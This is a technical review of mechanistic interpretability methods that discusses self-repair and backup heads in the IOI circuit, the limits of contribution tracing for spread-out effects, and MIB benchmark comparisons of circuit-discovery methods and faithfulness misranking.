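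One method for finding backup heads ablates three heads, then subtracts each remaining head's effect before the ablation from its effect afterward. It was tested on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, where Wang and colleagues had identified eight backups. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The figure was 66.5% for the best score computed on the intact model, a version of attribution patching with GradDrop, and 75.8% for the effects after ablation alone. The result also depended on which three heads were ablated. With other sets that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

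The backups also make the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in the full model and in a circuit without the backups, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. This test uses only one ablation, so it is much less demanding than the search that produced Wang and colleagues' gap of 3.09.

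A smaller gap does not prove that the method has found the right heads. Ranking heads only by their effects after the ablation reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but was worse at identifying the known backups. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each selected group together with the name movers, and compared the result with removing the known backups. The heads chosen by their method matched the known backups fairly well in their effect on the model's output probabilities, but only slightly better than random heads in their effect on the logit difference (a distance of 0.99 compared with 1.24).

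The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In tests on four types of head, a larger increase in effect correlated positively with the amount of repair measured in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the method completed circuits for repeating earlier text better than random selection did, but it beat the simpler approach of choosing the next strongest heads of the same type in only five.

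### Is self-repair a reaction or a release?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, rather than switching on after damage as the word "repair" suggests. On this view, they oppose a signal in every run, and ablating its source only removes this opposition.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to various points on the line between their values on the two statements. They call the position on this line the dose, λ, which is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. At each dose, they measured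 how much a later component supported the correct verdict and fitted

support(λ) = own + γ · λ

where "own" is the support that does not depend on the core, and γ is the response to the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, since it works against the core. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B on true statements, own was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. Its fitted support is −1.06 in the normal run, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 at the partner's value. A study that compared only the intact and ablated models would see this neuron improve by 0.73 and could take it for repair.

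If compensating components switched on after damage, their support would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that support changed roughly linearly with signal strength for 68 of 81 later neurons and other small units, of which 52 were counterweights. They chose these units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

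A smooth response is good evidence against a single switch, but weaker evidence for a straight line. The doses used to check the fit lay between doses already fitted, and a curve predicted the new measurements better than the line did. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so they could rise smoothly even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of standing opposition. It compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 means identical ones). Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction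 roughly in proportion, which would look like self-repair in an ablation study. But this pattern cannot explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without it.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit, using two of the name movers as the core. The intervention could reach ten heads in the circuit. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The steepest slope among the seven backup heads in the test was −0.13, and their slopes add up to only −0.32.

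Gong and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already present in the intact model. This explanation fits the negative name mover, which suppresses the name that the other heads predict. It fits the backup heads less well, because a head can have a negative slope and still support the answer. In their experiment, the backup heads together already favored the correct name in the intact model, contributing +0.57 to the logit difference, and their contribution rose to +1.68 after the ablation.

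The two papers therefore conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Both report that the backups have some effect before any ablation, and Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded more as they removed more of the name movers. Their method is designed to find a different part of the compensation, namely heads whose effect grows. A head that opposes the answer less once the signal is gone has a smaller effect, at least until it starts to support the answer. Compensation in IOI can include both negative heads opposing the answer less and backups supporting it more. McGrath and colleagues had already seen a similar mixture in Chinchilla.

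They disagree about whether the backups are merely released. The dose experiment may not be able to settle this, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. At the midpoint, the name movers no longer favour either name, but they still produce whatever output the two prompts have in common. If a backup responds to a general signal that some head has already moved a name, that signal could remain at every dose, whereas removing the name movers entirely would eliminate it. A better test would be to gradually reduce the name movers' whole output and record the backups on each prompt separately.

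The difference in interventions may also explain a disagreement about how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, but swapping a neuron's value for its value on a partner prompt does not necessarily do so.

Their work also suggests why self-repair looks so noisy. An ablation sets the core to a fixed value, but the corresponding dose depends on the core's values on the two prompts in each pair. Mean ablation of the name movers was close to the midpoint of those values on average, but for one of the two heads it fell outside their range on 40% of pairs. Some of the variation from prompt to prompt may therefore reflect the size of the intervention rather than the network's response.

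### Does tracing avoid the problem?

For the main components, Ferrando and Voita are right that tracing avoids the problem of self-repair. The name movers make large contributions in an ordinary run, so a trace can find them even though ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5%.

In the intact model, the eight backup heads contribute 0.57 in total, or about 0.07 each, compared with a logit difference of 2.57 in that experiment. A trace that keeps only the largest contributions will probably drop most of them. Lowering the threshold would include them, but it would also include many heads that contribute just as little and are not backups.

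Gong and colleagues' proof covers only scores based on activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model, so it does not rule out every score that avoids ablation. The path contributions of Liu and colleagues also use inputs between a baseline and the actual input, so they give each component of the OR function 0.5 when both are 1. This would reveal an active duplicate, since an unconnected component gets zero. But a backup that stayed at zero from the baseline to the input would also get zero.

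A trace that finds only the name movers and misses the backups may be a good account of how GPT-2 small produced "Mary" on one prompt, but it would be a poor guide to removing the ability, because the backups would preserve nearly all of it. A researcher who wants to remove the ability can use the traced heads as the primary set for conditional co-ablation, which looks for the heads that take over once those are removed. One round may not find every backup, so the researcher can add the new heads to the removed set and search again.

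## Can a short pathway stand for an effect spread over many components?

A short pathway can stand for an effect only if its components account for most of that effect. When many small contributions make up most of an output, a trace can correctly identify the largest contribution and still omit most of what produces the output. Suppose one unit contributes 5 and 100 others contribute 0.2 each. The output is 25, and a trace that keeps only the top unit accounts for 20% of it.

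The share of the effect covered grows slowly as more units are kept. The top ten account for 27%, and it takes 39 to reach half. A threshold rule jumps from keeping one unit at a cut-off of 0.3 to keeping all 101 at 0.1. A cumulative-share rule set at 80% keeps 76 units, but it chooses arbitrarily among the 100 equal ones, so a tiny change in the input could produce a very different list.

Suppose the network gives a certain answer whenever this output is above 10. Removing the largest unit lowers the output to 20 and leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all 100 small units lowers it to 5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one small unit doesn't change the answer, because it lowers the output by only 0.2. Redundant components also seem unimportant when ablated one at a time, but their single effects add up to less than their joint effect. In this example, the single effects add up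 to the full joint effect.

### Losses that compound over layers

A greedy trace applies its cut-off at every layer, so the losses compound. If it keeps 80% of the contributions at each of five layers, the complete paths carry 0.8⁵ of the output, or about 33%. Through 12 layers they carry 7%. To keep 80% of the output over five layers, the trace would have to keep almost 96% at each. The effective-path method of Qiu and colleagues can keep as little as half of each neuron's value, which would leave 3% after five layers.

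This calculation assumes that every node is a plain sum and that all contributions have the same sign. In the example network, m1 and m2 together contribute 14 to an output of 13, a share of 108%. A share of that size at each of five layers would compound to 145%.

Nonlinear nodes also break the rule. Suppose a unit receives inputs totalling 25 and outputs only the amount above 20. If we keep 80% of that total and remove the rest, the output falls from 5 to zero. If the unit instead passed on its input up to a ceiling of 10, removing the same inputs would not change its output.

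Attribution graphs avoid this compounding because they apply their cut-off to influence over the whole graph. *DifFRACT* reports that such pruning left 2.4 times fewer nodes and about ten times fewer edges, and raised the average relative error in the graph's sums by about 4 percentage points. The method also collects the contributions of features it never explored into separate error nodes, so a reader can see how much the graph leaves unexplained.

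### Coverage curves

A coverage curve shows how concentrated an effect is. The analyst ranks the units by contribution and plots the running total, as a fraction of the change in output, against the number of units included. In the opening example, the curve jumps to 20% and then climbs in a straight line by 0.8 percentage points per unit. If a few units accounted for most of the effect, the curve would rise steeply and then flatten.

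Liu and colleagues plotted these curves for their digit classifier with three hidden layers and more than a billion paths. The shares are theirs, and the counts follow from the size of the network:

| Unit | Share needed for half of the output | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Under 0.1% | Up to 1.6 million |
| Edges in a layer | About 1% | 160 between two hidden layers |
| Neurons in a layer | Close to 10% | 13 |

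Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. This is true if sparsity is measured as a share of all units, but not if it is measured as a count. A short explanation needs a small number of units, and by that standard 13 neurons are far better than a million paths.

Half coverage can also mislead when some contributions are negative. In the example network, adding the components from the largest contribution to the smallest gives 77%, 108%, 131% and finally 100% of the total effect. Each point on the curve is a net total, so the components not yet added may have larger contributions than the remaining gap suggests.

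A few paths can sometimes account for an effect. Liu and colleagues also studied a model of a mouse retina with 256 paths between cell types. At one moment, three of these paths were enough to reproduce the pattern of image regions driving one cell, with a correlation of 0.95. Correlation ignores overall size, so this result doesn't show that the three paths reproduced the pattern's strength.

### How large are circuits in language models?

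Circuit sizes give similar information about language models, though they are tested by ablation rather than by summing contributions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They scored individual feed-forward neurons at each position and greedily kept those with the highest scores. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

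A pathway also includes the connections between neurons, which can be too numerous to list on a page even when the neurons are not. When the researchers selected connections too, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score, then picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

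These interventions show that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but not that they carry most of the effect. If two answers score 25 and 24, a unit contributing 5 to the higher score can reverse their order, even though it supplies only a fifth of that score. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

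The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. According to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an ordinarily trained model needed about 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on the IOI task and about 16,000 to reach 95%. A version trained to resist adversarial inputs needed only 1,000 and 2,000. At a target of 70%, however, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit, so which model looks more concentrated depends on the faithfulness target.

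A fixed faithfulness target is therefore usually a better stopping rule than a fixed size. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tried both on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Keeping the top 2.5% of edges for every task probably included unnecessary edges in some spelling circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit above 0.85 faithfulness for each task separated the arithmetic and language circuits more clearly.

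A circuit that keeps a smaller percentage of a model's edges can still contain more edges if the model is larger. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept 29–32% of the edges in Pythia-70m and 2.5–3.2% in the larger Pythia-1.4b. If edges join attention heads and feed-forward blocks, Pythia-1.4b has roughly 57 times as many possible edges, so its circuits would still contain about five times as many edges as those in Pythia-70m. The Pythia-1.4b circuits also matched their model's output probabilities less closely.

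### Arithmetic as a sum of many rules

Arithmetic is one of the clearest cases of a spread effect. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each of the four operations.

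The researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to one operand being in a certain range. The researchers call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Several weak rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to every number from 140 to 160, and a third adds 1 to every number ending in 8. Only 158 receives all three. Without the first neuron, 158 ties with 148, and without the second, it ties with 168 and 178. Without the third, every number from 150 to 160 ties. A trace that kept only one of these neurons would include a real contributor but would not show why the answer is 158.

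Ablation supports this account. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts that type applied to, so the other rules still produced many correct answers. The model's mistakes also support the account. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score.

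The same neurons also work on other forms of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For addition and subtraction, the neurons shared by all three formats approached full faithfulness at roughly 100 to 500 per layer, while multiplication and division needed more. All these figures cover only the last stage of the calculation, because the researchers left the attention heads and the earlier layers running normally.

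They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction mistakes. So a small part of a mechanism spread over many components can be enough to correct an answer when the rest of the network is still contributing.

### Features that matter only together

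A feature can also have little effect alone but more in combination with others. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, looked for such features among cross-layer transcoder features, the kind used in attribution graphs. On an average IOI prompt, 4,188 features were active in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in Gemma 2 2B, counting a feature once for each position where it was active. When they replaced the features one at a time, only about 255 in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect. The researchers attribute this to redundancy and compensation.

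Some of the zeros may come from features that have the same activation on both prompts, like m1. This cannot explain them all, because a gradient score is also zero for such features, yet it still ranked hundreds more features usefully. The researchers kept different numbers of features and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's. These are the results for IOI in Llama, where lower is better:

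| How they ranked the features | 50 kept | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Effect of replacing each one alone | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Gradient estimate | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gradient estimate with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Ranking features by replacing them one at a time works well at 50 features but hardly improves after that, because the ranking becomes random once the features with a measurable effect run out. The gradient-based rankings differ at 50 features but have converged by 400. Even at 800, rankings by activation size and single replacement still perform worse than the gradient-based rankings.

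The synergy score in the last row measures whether two features do more together than separately:

synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

where M is how much of the original behaviour returns when only those features are present. In the example network, if m4 is the smaller of a and b, restoring either one alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 3, so their synergy is 3. If m4 is the larger, either one alone already gives 3, so the synergy is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

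Testing every pair would take too long, so Chen and colleagues use synergy only to decide close cases:

1. Rank the features by the gradient estimate, and split them into a core that is safe from removal and a boundary group near the cut-off.
2. For each boundary feature, measure its synergy with eight core features and take the median.
3. Scale the result by the core features' own effects, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
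4. Add three times this value to the feature's scaled gradient score, and fill the remaining places with the highest scorers.

In one case, this kept a feature for words beginning with "J" that had fallen just below the cut-off. Its synergy was 0.156 with a later feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", which supplies much of the same information.

Overall, synergy mattered much less than the number of features. With 50 features, synergy raised faithfulness in Llama from 0.27 to 0.30, while increasing the number of features to 800 raised it to 0.76. Measuring synergy cannot reveal an effect that is merely spread out. In the opening example, two small units contribute 0.2 each and 0.4 together, so every pair has a synergy of zero.

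Chen and colleagues also found that it took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the top 100, and concluded that most active features are causally irrelevant. But using only the top 100 still leaves a distance of 1.13 from the original model. Adding the next 700 reduces it to 0.22, so many of those 700 must matter.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated groups of three features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of measurements and larger in only 0.14%. These results seem at first to contradict the idea of synergy, and Kendiukhov interprets them as redundancy without synergy.

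However, the signs reverse when an experiment removes features instead of restoring them. If two features need each other, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. If they are redundant, the joint effect is more than that sum. Kendiukhov's result could therefore come from features that need each other, a combination that Chen and colleagues score as positive.

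Kendiukhov also traced all 4,065 active features in one layer and found 1.39 million effects on later features. The 72 best-connected features had more than 1,000 effects each, but none had more than 2,138, so together they account for at most 11% of the total, and a trace through only these features would miss most of the effects.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Whether an effect counts as spread out depends on what the analyst treats as one unit. If we group the 100 small units in the opening example into a block, the block contributes 20, and a trace that keeps one unit accounts for 80% of the output instead of 20%. The explanation is shorter, but it leaves out what happens inside the block. Similarly, arithmetic in Llama 3 8B can be described as using a few attention heads and either most of the feed-forward blocks or thousands of neurons within those blocks.

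The choice of coordinates for a vector can make a simple effect look complicated. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the entries of a feed-forward block's output vector needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from its neurons. A single neuron can write to thousands of these entries, so its effect appears as thousands of small contributions.

Learned features can shorten a circuit too. For Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports average circuits of 226 features or 2,242 neurons. Ablating either kind of circuit reduced task performance by a similar amount, and both were about equally specific to the task. Arora and colleagues also needed more neurons than features when they scored units with integrated gradients. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which takes gradients after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives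 the same result on that input. Part of the apparent advantage of features may therefore come from the scoring method. Their additional results for Gemma 2 2B support this, but they compared neurons with features only on verb agreement, so the scoring method may not explain the whole tenfold difference.

Grouping works best when the units in a group have related functions. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests this kind of grouping for the arithmetic neurons. In a small sample from Llama 3 8B, a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to a circuit for the hundreds digit, and one for even answers belonged to a circuit for the units digit. If this holds more widely, three groups of neurons, one for each digit, could account for much of what looks like thousands of separate rules.

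## How do traced circuits score when they are tested by ablation?

When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, circuits traced by following the largest contributions score far below those built with attribution patching, and on a few tasks they score below random circuits. Most of the evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), in which Mueller and colleagues compared Ferrando and Voita's tracing method (information flow routes) with methods that measure or estimate causal effects.

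### Tasks and scores

MIB covers IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions in an easy and a challenge set. Its four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Arad and colleagues explain that the benchmark keeps only the eleven combinations of task and model where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

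To test a circuit, the benchmark gives everything outside it the values from a fixed counterfactual prompt, which pushes the model towards a different answer. Each method supplies nine circuits, which contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges, and two scores summarise how faithful they are:

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges. A higher performance ratio is better, and a distance of 0 is perfect.

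For a small calculation, take m1 to m4 in the example network and keep one, two, three and then all four of them, with a and b kept whenever m4 is. Each size counts for a quarter of the curve:

| Ranking | Order | Faithfulness at each size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute contribution | m1, m2, m3, m4 | 0, 1.33, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Signed indirect effect | m2, m4, m1, m3 | 1.33, 2.33, 2.33, 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
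| Absolute indirect effect | m2, m3, m4, m1 | 1.33, 0, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the distance is (1 + 0.33 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.58. The signed ranking has the best performance ratio and the worst distance because it leaves out m3 until the end, which exaggerates the effect. The contribution ranking mistakenly puts m1 first.

In the real benchmark, both scores depend mostly on large circuits and reveal little about circuits small enough for a person to read. Circuits with 20% to 50% of the edges cover 0.3 of the curve's width, while all the circuits up to 1% cover only 0.01. If a method's circuits transmit nothing at any size up to 50%, and the curve then rises in a straight line to the full model, the distance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is about what random circuits score. A method can have a distance of 0.03 even if its circuits transmit nothing until they contain 3% of the edges.

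### Tracing compared with attribution patching

These are the circuit-model distances for GPT-2 small on IOI and for Llama 3.1 on all five of its tasks:

| Model and task | Information flow routes | Random | Attribution patching, compared with mean | Attribution patching, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1, IOI | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
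| Llama 3.1, arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, science (easy) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, science (challenge) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Tracing did worse than random in three of the eleven combinations, two of which are in this table. If circuits that transmit nothing score 0.75, a score of 0.83 means that some of the traced circuits did worse than that, either by pushing the model towards the wrong answer or by greatly exaggerating its preference for the right one.

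Tracing did much better on a small model with a known circuit, where researchers can check the edges directly. The score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Information flow routes scored 0.71, the same as attribution patching with integrated gradients. Exact edge patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from assigning edges random scores. So an edge in a real mechanism does not always have a large effect when patched alone. A method can also recover many of the right edges in a small model without producing faithful circuits in a language model.

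The gap in the table doesn't show what exactly is wrong with tracing, because the methods differ in several ways. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt. Attribution patching normally compares the same two prompts as the test, but information flow routes use no counterfactual prompt, so components like m1 take up space in a traced circuit without improving its score.

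The version of attribution patching that compares each component with its mean gives a rough idea of how much the counterfactual matters. For GPT-2 on IOI, switching to the mean raises the distance from 0.03 to 0.29, two-thirds of the gap between attribution patching and tracing. In Llama, the average over the five tasks rises only from 0.08 to 0.15, while tracing averages 0.59. The lack of a counterfactual therefore seems to explain much of the gap in GPT-2 but little of it in Llama, although a mean is a better comparison than none.

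Information flow routes also don't account for how an edge affects the answer, while attribution patching scores an edge by its effect on the difference between two answers. An experiment by Arora and colleagues suggests that this omission matters more than the lack of a counterfactual. They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying each activation by the gradient of a logit difference, with zero rather than a counterfactual activation as the comparison value. Their main findings on verb agreement held, including that circuits made of neurons were much smaller than circuits made of entries of the feed-forward blocks' output vectors. A fairer test of tracing would subtract the trace of each counterfactual prompt, as Ferrando and Voita did for IOI.

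### Newer scores

The 2025 competition based on MIB used the leaderboard's private test set, which includes names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Three teams entered eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues report these averages over IOI in GPT-2, IOI in Qwen and multiple choice in Qwen:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 1.59 |
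| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning, started from gradient scores | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Edge pruning trains a mask that sets how much of each edge to keep. Adding it to the average raised the performance ratio, but the distance only matched the baseline, which was already close to zero. In the results table by Arad and colleagues, the newer entries appear slightly better than the baseline on distance because the table's baseline figures match those for the public test set. Small differences in multiple choice also mean little, since each test set has only 50 questions.

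Mondorf's team also tried adding information flow routes to their combination of methods. They first rescaled the other methods' scores so that the edges into each node added up to 1, as they do in a trace. The results were clearly weaker than the baseline, and the team left tracing out of their entries.

An entry can also have a good average but fail on one task. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues, which combined integer programming with a filter for unstable edges, had a distance of 0.03 or less in five of its nine combinations. On multiple choice in Llama, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients.

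Arora and colleagues also tested RelP, their relevance-based scoring method, on the benchmark. Many current feed-forward blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and activation times gradient counts the product twice. If the quantities are 2 and 3, it scores each as 6, so the scores add up to 12 although the product is 6. Part of RelP corrects this by halving the gradient, so each quantity scores 3 and the total is 6.

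In Llama 3.1, RelP had these circuit-model distances:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science (easy) | Science (challenge) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

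RelP's average score on the benchmark is level with that of plain attribution patching, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method. They report only the best of several RelP variants. RelP holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, as attribution graphs do, and still finds faithful circuits, so these simplifications alone cannot explain why information flow routes do badly.

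*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), whose method works from the representations of the answer tokens, also reports scores comparable to those of attribution patching on IOI, verb agreement and multiple choice.

### Can a worse circuit get a better score?

All these rankings depend on how the test ablates the rest of the model. In the example network, a circuit with only m1 has a faithfulness of 0 under counterfactual ablation, while a circuit with only m4 and its inputs has a faithfulness of 1. Under zero ablation, the two circuits output 10 and 3 of the full 13, so their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.23. A greedy trace chooses m1, which is the right choice under zero ablation but the wrong one under counterfactual ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that switching the ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

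Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits of equal size. They started from published circuits for four language tasks and swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. They then measured two things for each circuit:

1. Faithfulness on 100 prompts, here the similarity between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full model.
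2. Agreement on 100 other prompts, meaning how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. This measurement always used resampled values outside the circuit.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness has lower agreement. These are the shares of misranked pairs among the edited circuits, depending on the ablation used to measure faithfulness:

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
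|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Misranking also occurred in ten small models with known mechanisms, where the rate with resampled values ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. Some edited circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour. Misranking was more common among circuits that four automated methods had found for the language tasks. With resampled values, the circuit with lower agreement had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

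Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so they compute values they would not compute in the intact model. For example, if m4 is the smaller of a and b, a circuit that keeps m4 and a but sets b to 0 changes m4 from 3 to 0. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly observes that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway that enters the same component.

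To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the signals from the intact model. The ranking reversed in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem, but the researchers selected the cases, so it doesn't show what share of all misrankings those inputs cause.

Agreement is also not obviously the better measure. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The first circuit scores much better on faithfulness because its probabilities are almost identical to the model's, but the second scores better on agreement because its top answer matches. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a tie can flip an answer. Near-ties may account for some of the misrankings, but the researchers found 333 pairs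 of edited circuits for the language tasks in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score lost at least five percentage points of agreement, even when both measurements used resampled values.

The high rates in the zero-ablation column should be read differently because the two measurements there use different ablations. A rate of 53.4% mainly means that the greater-than circuits' rankings under zero ablation and resampling are unrelated. The circuit does not run under the conditions of the intact model in either measurement.

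These results make differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the leading methods on MIB hard to trust, particularly since Geng and colleagues also found misranking when they scored circuits by logit difference. Misranking is much less likely to explain the gap between tracing and attribution patching, which is large and appears on several tasks and models.

### Different circuits with the same function

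When a circuit scores high, other circuits may score just as high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of them. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

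Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, even though the circuits looked specialised, with different edges for different bands and larger circuits for rare tokens. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, and swapping internal activations between bands did not harm performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits.

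The paper attributes the differences to the search. When several edges can replace one another, a greedy method keeps some and drops the others. A small change in the input can change which ones it keeps, as the order of testing does for a and b in the example network. Because the circuits share a core, it may help to repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The main result concerns only connections between whole components, so rare and common tokens could still use different features inside the same component.

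A looser test would have hidden some of this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. Suppose an earlier node feeds both a and b, m4 is the smaller of a and b, and the circuit includes only the node's connection to a. Keeping only that connection leaves m4 at 0. Keeping all of the node's connections restores m4 to 3, so the circuit appears to work because of the edge to b, which it does not contain. In the copying experiments, the looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

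Equally good circuits can contain different edges, so a traced circuit that overlaps little with a published one isn't necessarily wrong. For the same reason, different edges in the traces of two prompts are weak evidence that the model handled the prompts differently.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of a task

A better way to compare two circuits is to test each one on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did this with 32 versions of four tasks. The versions differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. One version of IOI, for example, had three people instead of two. Another task was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the contents of one box. A circuit counted as failing on another version if its faithfulness was lower than that of the version's own circuit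 by more than the expected sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
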